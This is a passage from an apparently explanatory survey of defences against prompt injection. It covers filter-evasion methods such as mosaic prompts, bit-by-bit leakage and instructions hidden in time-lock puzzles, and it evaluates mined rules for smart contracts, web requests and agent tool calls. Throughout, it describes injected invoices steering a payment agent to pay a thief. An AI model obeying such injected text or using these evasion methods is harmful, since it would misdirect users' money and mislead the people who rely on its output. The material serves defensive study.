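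They also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden. Even a model with only two permitted answers can reveal a text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, 1,000 characters would take 8,000 queries. The attacker must know how to fit the pieces together, which limits the method in practice. The seller cannot question the summariser like this, but can spread a false impression over several reviews. A filter that checks each review separately cannot judge their combined effect.

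*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles to prove a result about input filters. A computer can create such a puzzle quickly but can solve it only by a long calculation whose steps must be done in order. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside the puzzle and has to deliver it in a prompt that looks benign.

A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker takes a model that writes innocent prompts and replaces its random numbers with ones derived from the puzzle. Anyone who knows how the model works can recover those numbers from the finished text. A filter that runs much faster than the guarded model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the numbers from random ones or the prompt from a benign one. The guarded model has enough time to solve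 the puzzle and obey the instruction.

These prompts would be a nearly perfect mimicry attack because they would match benign text on every measurement a fast filter could make. Fogla and colleagues' blended packets only approximated normal byte frequencies.

The proof requires that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that benign prompts vary enough to conceal a puzzle. A shop that screens free text with six fast rules plausibly meets the last two conditions. But the theorem shows only that some model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues construct that model to prove it, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before, including one in Ethereum smart contracts that cost its victims more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise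 that a filter will stop everything, but it is not evidence that any model in use searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys them.

### Applications with few possible inputs

None of these results shows that filtering must fail when an application accepts only a small set of inputs. An eight-digit order number has 100 million possible values, or about 27 bits, which is far too few for a secure time-lock puzzle. If each test took one second, a developer could try every value in about 28 hours by running 1,000 copies of the application. Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which users can send only prompts built from approved templates and the provider checks every combination in advance. They warn that the number of combinations may make this impractical, and that the model becomes little more than a lookup table.

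The results do not show that such applications are safe either, because model outputs vary and an input that was harmless in one run may cause harm in another. The developer also has to repeat the tests after replacing the model. The approach does not work for free text, because even a 40-character review has too many possible wordings to test.

Restricting the input blocks instructions more effectively than false information. For example, a seller cannot write an instruction in a field that accepts only a star rating, but can still give a leaking kettle a false five-star rating.

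### Planning for injections that succeed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to plan for attacks that get through. In an article the Centre published on 8 December 2025, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix this weakness in an ordinary program, but not in a language model. David C concludes that a language model may not be suitable for an application that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

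The article therefore emphasizes fixed limits on what a system can do over keeping malicious text away from the model. It recommends a principle from an online discussion: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers should not have access to tools that those strangers may not use. The article also warns readers about products marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection.

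This approach still allows filters. David C accepts techniques that make injection harder, and wants operators to know what normal operation looks like so they can recognise suspicious activity. Rules learned from benign traffic could help them do this, and a false alarm in a log does less harm than rejecting an honest review.

Limits on actions protect an agent that can make payments much better than they protect the review summariser, which has no tools to misuse. The harm there comes from the summary. The operator could use ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions in the text, to count the reviews that mention leaking and show that number next to each summary. The seller's five false reviews would raise the count from eight to 13.

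## Mined rules on transactions, requests and tool calls, 2024 to 2026

Developers can limit what a system does with rules written by hand or mined from records of normal operation. Daikon, for example, mines such rules for program variables. Since 2024, researchers have mined rules for blockchain transactions, web requests and the tool calls of LLM agents. These rules constrain amounts, accounts and sequences of operations, so an attacker can't satisfy them just by choosing different words.

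### Smart contracts and the attack on Harvest Finance

Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Many contracts hold their users' money. A user starts a transaction by calling one of a contract's functions, which may call other contracts. If a condition in the contract fails, the transaction normally "reverts", which cancels all its effects.

Smart contracts suit mined rules well because past transactions are public and a contract that checks a rule can stop an attack before any money moves. But the contract's code is also public, so attackers can read the rules.

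*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an attack on Harvest Finance, an investment service that lost about $33.8 million in October 2020. The attacker used a flash loan, a large loan that lasts for a single transaction, to distort prices on an exchange that Harvest relied on. While the prices were wrong, the attacker deposited 49.98 million USDC, a digital currency, then restored the prices and withdrew 50.30 million USDC. The attacker did this three times in a single transaction.

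The attack transaction withdrew more from the contract and used more gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, than any earlier transaction. It was also the first in which another contract, rather than a user's own account, called the withdrawal function. A rule based on any one of these differences would have stopped it.

### Mining rules from transaction history

Chen and colleagues built Trace2Inv, a tool that fills in 23 templates from a contract's history. They took most of the templates from earlier research and from 2,181 checks found in 63 audited projects. They left out most of those checks because each was useful only for a single service.

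Some templates have no blanks to fill, such as the rule that calls must come directly from a user's account. Trace2Inv keeps such a rule only if every recorded transaction satisfies it. When a template sets a cap, Trace2Inv uses the largest recorded value as the limit. It also traces each transferred amount back to the stored values and inputs that determined it, and caps those values and inputs. Long and colleagues' file rectifier similarly looked for the fields that influenced how much memory a program reserved.

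To enforce a rule, a developer adds it to the contract as a condition. Nobody can edit a deployed contract, but many contracts forward calls to a second contract that the developer can replace. On four contracts, the most effective combinations of rules raised gas use by at most 4.1%, or 0.7% after optimisation.

Chen and colleagues tested Trace2Inv on 42 contracts that had been the victims of 27 exploits between 2020 and 2022, with total losses of over $2 billion. They mined rules from 70% of the transactions before each attack and measured false positives on the other 30%. These are the results for six of the rules:

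| Rule | Exploits blocked | Average false-positive rate | Exploits still fully blocked if the attacker knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the gas available when a function starts | 18 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Cap on the values that determine a transfer | 18 | 1.6% | 12 |
| Cap on the amount withdrawn in one call | 17 | 0.4% | 12 |
| Calls only from users' own accounts | 15 | 0.2% | 15 |
| Cap on the gas a function uses | 15 | 2.6% | 15 |
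| No deposit and withdrawal by the same user in one block | 11 | 0% | 10 |

A blockchain adds transactions to its ledger in batches called blocks, so the last rule makes a user wait briefly between depositing and withdrawing money.

Rules about quantities that drift over time worked badly. A rule that required prices to stay within their recorded range, plus a 20% margin, rejected 22.3% of legitimate transactions because prices later moved outside that range and stayed there.

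Enforcing every rule that fits the recorded transactions was even worse. The rival tool InvCon+ produced an average of 2,054 rules per contract, which together rejected 73.55% of legitimate transactions. If false positives were independent across rules, an average rate of 0.065% per rule would produce that result.

Trace2Inv's best combinations used only a few templates. One required calls to come from users' accounts and to satisfy either the cap on transfer values or the same-block rule. It blocked 20 exploits with a false-positive rate of 0.28%. A stricter combination required calls to come from users' accounts and to satisfy the caps on both transfer values and gas used. It blocked 23 exploits with a false-positive rate of 3.99%. Chen and colleagues chose these combinations after seeing which exploits each rule blocked, then tested them on the same exploits, so the combinations might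 do worse against new attacks.

Two apparent false positives turned out to be earlier, unreported thefts. Both were in the part of the record meant for measuring false positives, but an unreported theft in the part used to learn the rules would have loosened them.

### Attackers who know the rules

Chen and colleagues went through every blocked exploit by hand and asked whether an attacker who knew the rule could change the exploit and still profit.

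The cap on available gas tied for the most exploits blocked, but an attacker can easily avoid it by passing less gas to the function, because the calling contract sets that amount. In 17 of the 18 cases, the attacker would have made about the same profit, and in the other case a smaller one. The cap on gas used is much harder to avoid, because the gas used depends on the work that the attack makes the function do.

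The rule requiring a user's own account stopped all 15 of its exploits even when the attacker knew about it. A complicated attack usually needs a contract to carry out its steps within one transaction. Without one, the attacker would have to split the steps across several transactions, which rules out a flash loan, and would have to put up the money and risk other traders stepping in between transactions. Of the 27 exploits, 17 used flash loans. But Chen and colleagues warned that a planned change to Ethereum was expected to let attackers avoid this rule completely, so a rule can stop working without any change to the contract it protects.

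An attacker can sometimes avoid a cap on withdrawals by making several smaller ones. Splitting the withdrawal would have preserved the profit in 5 of 17 cases. In the other 12, the attack needed a large movement of money to push the contract into a profitable state, which smaller withdrawals could not do. Legitimate users rarely need such a state. Chen and colleagues examined ten legitimate transactions that the cap had blocked and found that the users could have split their withdrawals in every case.

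According to the paper, even when attackers knew the rules, the rules made attacks impossible or unprofitable in 84.21% of cases. This matches 64 of the 76 blocks in the last five rows of the table, so it leaves out the easily avoided cap on available gas. If that cap replaced the cap on gas used, the figure would be 49 of 79, or 62%. Across all 23 templates, it is about 65%. Most blocks survive an informed attacker on all three counts, but the paper's figure is the highest. The analysis also depended on the researchers' ability to think of ways round each rule. They did not have anyone rewrite and run the exploits.

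### Rules written after the attack

In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules by hand. For each of 28 past Ethereum exploits, two of them independently spent up to eight hours writing a rule to stop it, using published analyses and working code for the attack. The final rules blocked all 28 exploits.

One rule protects a function that sends the same amount to several recipients. The function multiplies the amount by the number of recipients, and this multiplication overflowed in the April 2018 attack on BeautyChain, much as Dillo's calculation of image size had. The rule limits the amount to the largest number the contract can store divided by the number of recipients, so the product cannot overflow, regardless of who sends the transaction.

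To check that the rules did not disrupt ordinary use, Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 past transactions on the modified contracts. The outcome was the same for 98.3% of them, and the rules changed it for 1.4%.

These results show that a simple rule could have stopped each attack, but they don't show that anyone would have found the rule beforehand. Three automated tools, including InvCon+, recovered only 2 of the 28 rules. Bobadilla and colleagues did not test Trace2Inv, which had blocked 20 exploits in Chen and colleagues' comparison, compared with three for InvCon+. Bobadilla and colleagues' security test replayed the original attacks and reconstructions of them, so it does not measure how well the rules would stop an attacker who had read them.

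### Rules that link web requests to a database

A web request can be harmful even if it looks exactly like a legitimate one. On Train-Ticket, an open-source booking system, an attacker could get two refunds for one ticket by sending the refund request twice. The second request was nearly identical to the first, but by then the ticket was no longer a paid order.

An older tool, WebNorm, learned from the logs that users look up an order before requesting a refund for it. Normal users did this because of how the website worked, but the attacker had also looked up the order, so the rule didn't help detect the attack. *MINES* (Zhang, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) set out to find the rule that mattered, which is that the order must still be marked as paid in the database.

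The MINES tool treats each type of request as a table whose columns are the request's parameters. It gives a language model the names and types of these columns, of the columns in the application's database, and of the fields that describe the logged-in user. The model proposes links between them, such as from the order number in a refund request to the table of orders. The model then writes constraints on the linked data as Python code. MINES runs this code on normal logs and returns any violations to the model, which revises or drops the constraint. Oca does much the same for a program's own variables.

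The check against normal logs was necessary because the model's first constraints wrongly flagged 19.7% of normal log entries for Train-Ticket and 89.2% for NiceFish, a second application. After revision they flagged none, but only because the method removes any constraint that those logs violate.

The more useful test used separate logs of a language model imitating ordinary users. MINES again raised no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues counted alarms in groups of 20 log entries, and Train-Ticket had about 400 groups. If the groups were independent, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.75% per group would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. The test therefore rules out a high false-positive rate, but the true rate could still be high enough to cause problems for a busy website.

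MINES detected 94.8% of the attacks on Train-Ticket and 91.7% of those on NiceFish. A comparison of language models in the same paper lists only 83.3% for NiceFish, apparently with the same model, and does not explain the difference. MINES caught every attack that the researchers made by inserting abnormal values into normal logs, but it caught only 89.6% of the full attacks they scripted on Train-Ticket and 83.4% of those on NiceFish.

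None of these attackers tried to evade the rules. MINES missed one attack that set the seat class to 5, when only 0 and 1 were valid. Column names alone don't show which values are valid, and MINES found the rule once the researchers added a line of documentation. A range learned from recorded values would probably have caught this attack, so the two ways of finding rules could complement each other.

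MINES also checks requests after the application has carried them out, so it can alert the operator to a double refund only once the attacker has the money. To block the second refund, the operator would have to move the check into the application.

### Rules on an agent's tool calls

*Agent-Sentry* applies a similar idea to LLM agents. It examines each tool call that would change something, such as sending an email or a payment, and checks where each argument came from. The recipient of a payment, for example, may come from the user's request, a trusted tool, or an email or file that an outsider could have written.

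The system can judge this information with either a standard classifier that combines many small decision trees or rules mined from 11 hand-written checks. One check warns if an argument comes from a tool that never supplied it in legitimate runs, and another approves a call if every sensitive value appears word for word in the user's request. The rules block combinations of warnings that occurred only in attacks and allow combinations of approvals that occurred only in legitimate calls.

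If the result is unclear, the system compares the arguments with a list of values from legitimate runs. If it is still unclear, another language model decides whether the call serves the user's request.

Fitting this system requires examples of successful attacks as well as benign traffic. The researchers used 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 runs in which an injection had succeeded, and labelled each action in the injected runs as malicious or benign. An operator without such attack data would have to attack its own agent to create it.

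| Runs used for the test | Version | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, held out from fitting | Classifier | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Same collection, held out from fitting | Mined rules | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| Other benchmarks, not used for fitting | Classifier | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| Other benchmarks, not used for fitting | Mined rules | 95.0% | 20.9% |
| Other benchmarks, also used for fitting | Mined rules | 94.3% | 4.9% |

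The paper uses the figures in the last row for its main comparison with other defences, but the researchers tested the rules on the same runs they had fitted them to. When they fitted the system to other data, it blocked between a fifth and slightly more than a third of legitimate runs.

The paper attributes much of this loss to how the users in those benchmarks phrased their requests. Many asked the agent to pay a bill without saying who should receive the money, so the agent had to take the recipient from a file. An injected recipient also comes from a file, so the two cases look alike to the first part of the system. Users could avoid many of these errors by naming the recipient, but the agent would then be less useful to them.

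In the test with reworded injections, the system blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks for each of three phrasings. The researchers took the phrasings from existing attacks and replayed recorded runs, so the test did not include an adaptive attacker searching for a way past the system. They acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to attacks that follow the usual pattern of a legitimate run and seem to match the user's request, such as a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number. The system also relies on the agent's model to report where each value came from, with some checks, and an injection might influence those reports.

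### Paying only known recipients

Suppose the shop that sells kettles lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices. Last year the shop made 600 payments to 40 accounts. The developer derives a rule from these payments, that money may go only to those 40 accounts, and enforces it in the software that sends the money.

A thief emails an invoice with an instruction to pay a new account. The instruction may be clumsy or fluent, or imitate one of the shop's own records. The thief may also leave it out and simply claim that a regular supplier has changed banks. No filter on the text could reliably reject that lie, just as none could reliably reject the seller's false reviews. But every version works only if the agent sends money to an account that is not on the list, so the rule stops them all, however the invoice is worded.

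The rule also stops the first payment to an honest new supplier, or to an existing one that really has changed banks. The developer can estimate how often this will happen. If past and future payments are exchangeable, the next payment is as likely as any earlier one to go to an account that appears only once in the record. Suppose 12 of the 600 payments went to accounts that the shop paid only once. The next payment then has about a 12/600, or 2%, chance of going to a new account. At last year's rate, that is about one payment a month, which a person could approve.

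The rule doesn't limit the amount. If an injection changes a £450 payment to a regular courier into £4,500, the payment passes because the recipient is still on the list. The developer could cap payments to each account at the largest recorded amount, say £520. An attacker could then ask for £520 several times, as some attackers on smart contracts could split a large withdrawal, so the developer would also need a daily limit. If the courier's limit were £1,000, an injection could still waste up to that much in a day, but no wording could make the agent pay more. *Agent-Sentry* leaves amounts off its list of known values because they change from one payment to the next.

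### Rules on wording and rules on effects

An attacker can evade a text filter if the filter's accepted set A overlaps the steering set S. For rules on actions, let P be the actions the rules permit and H the actions that would cause the harm the attacker wants. The model can cause that harm only by taking an action in both P and H, whatever text it reads.

P consists of payments to 40 accounts within certain limits, so the shop's operator can inspect it much more easily than A. Replacing the model can change S, but not P or H. If the thief wants money in a new account, P and H do not overlap, so the attack fails even if the injection takes complete control of the model. The payment must still pass software that does not interpret persuasive text.

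A rule on structured data can still be easy to evade if it checks something the attack doesn't need. The cap on available gas applied to a precise number, but the theft didn't depend on that number, so the attacker could easily change it. WebNorm's rule about looking up an order also checked something incidental to the attack. A perplexity limit has the same weakness, because a prompt injection can easily do without high-perplexity text. By contrast, a thief cannot steal from the shop without sending money somewhere, and a double refund requires the application to refund an order that is no longer paid, so rules on those actions limit the harm itself.

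A developer can't learn this distinction from past data, because both kinds of rule fit it equally well. Somebody has to know what harm the attacker could do and which values that harm depends on. Chen and colleagues got much of this knowledge from auditors' checks, and Bobadilla and colleagues got much of it from studying the attacks.

### Harm through permitted actions and through text

Attackers can still use any action that the rules permit. *Agent-Sentry* gives the example of an address that some users legitimately email and that an injection also targets. A list of permitted recipients either includes the address and lets the attack through, or excludes it and blocks the legitimate emails. The system tries to distinguish the attack from legitimate emails by checking where the address came from and whether the user asked for an email, but this requires judging the user's intention, which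 is harder than comparing an address with a list. Attackers may also put false or confidential contents in an email to a recipient the user named.

An attacker can also try to get onto the list of known suppliers, for example by selling the shop a £20 box of labels, and may later receive an injected payment. Limits on amounts still apply, but a new supplier has little history for learning a limit. An agent with several tools needs rules on each one, because a rule in the payment software does not stop the agent from buying gift cards through a web browser.

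Rules on tool calls also do not cover the text of an agent's answers, so even an agent with well-protected tools can cause harm when people act on what it writes. If the agent can't pay the thief's account, it may still tell the shop's bookkeeper that a supplier has changed banks, and the bookkeeper may then add the account to the list.
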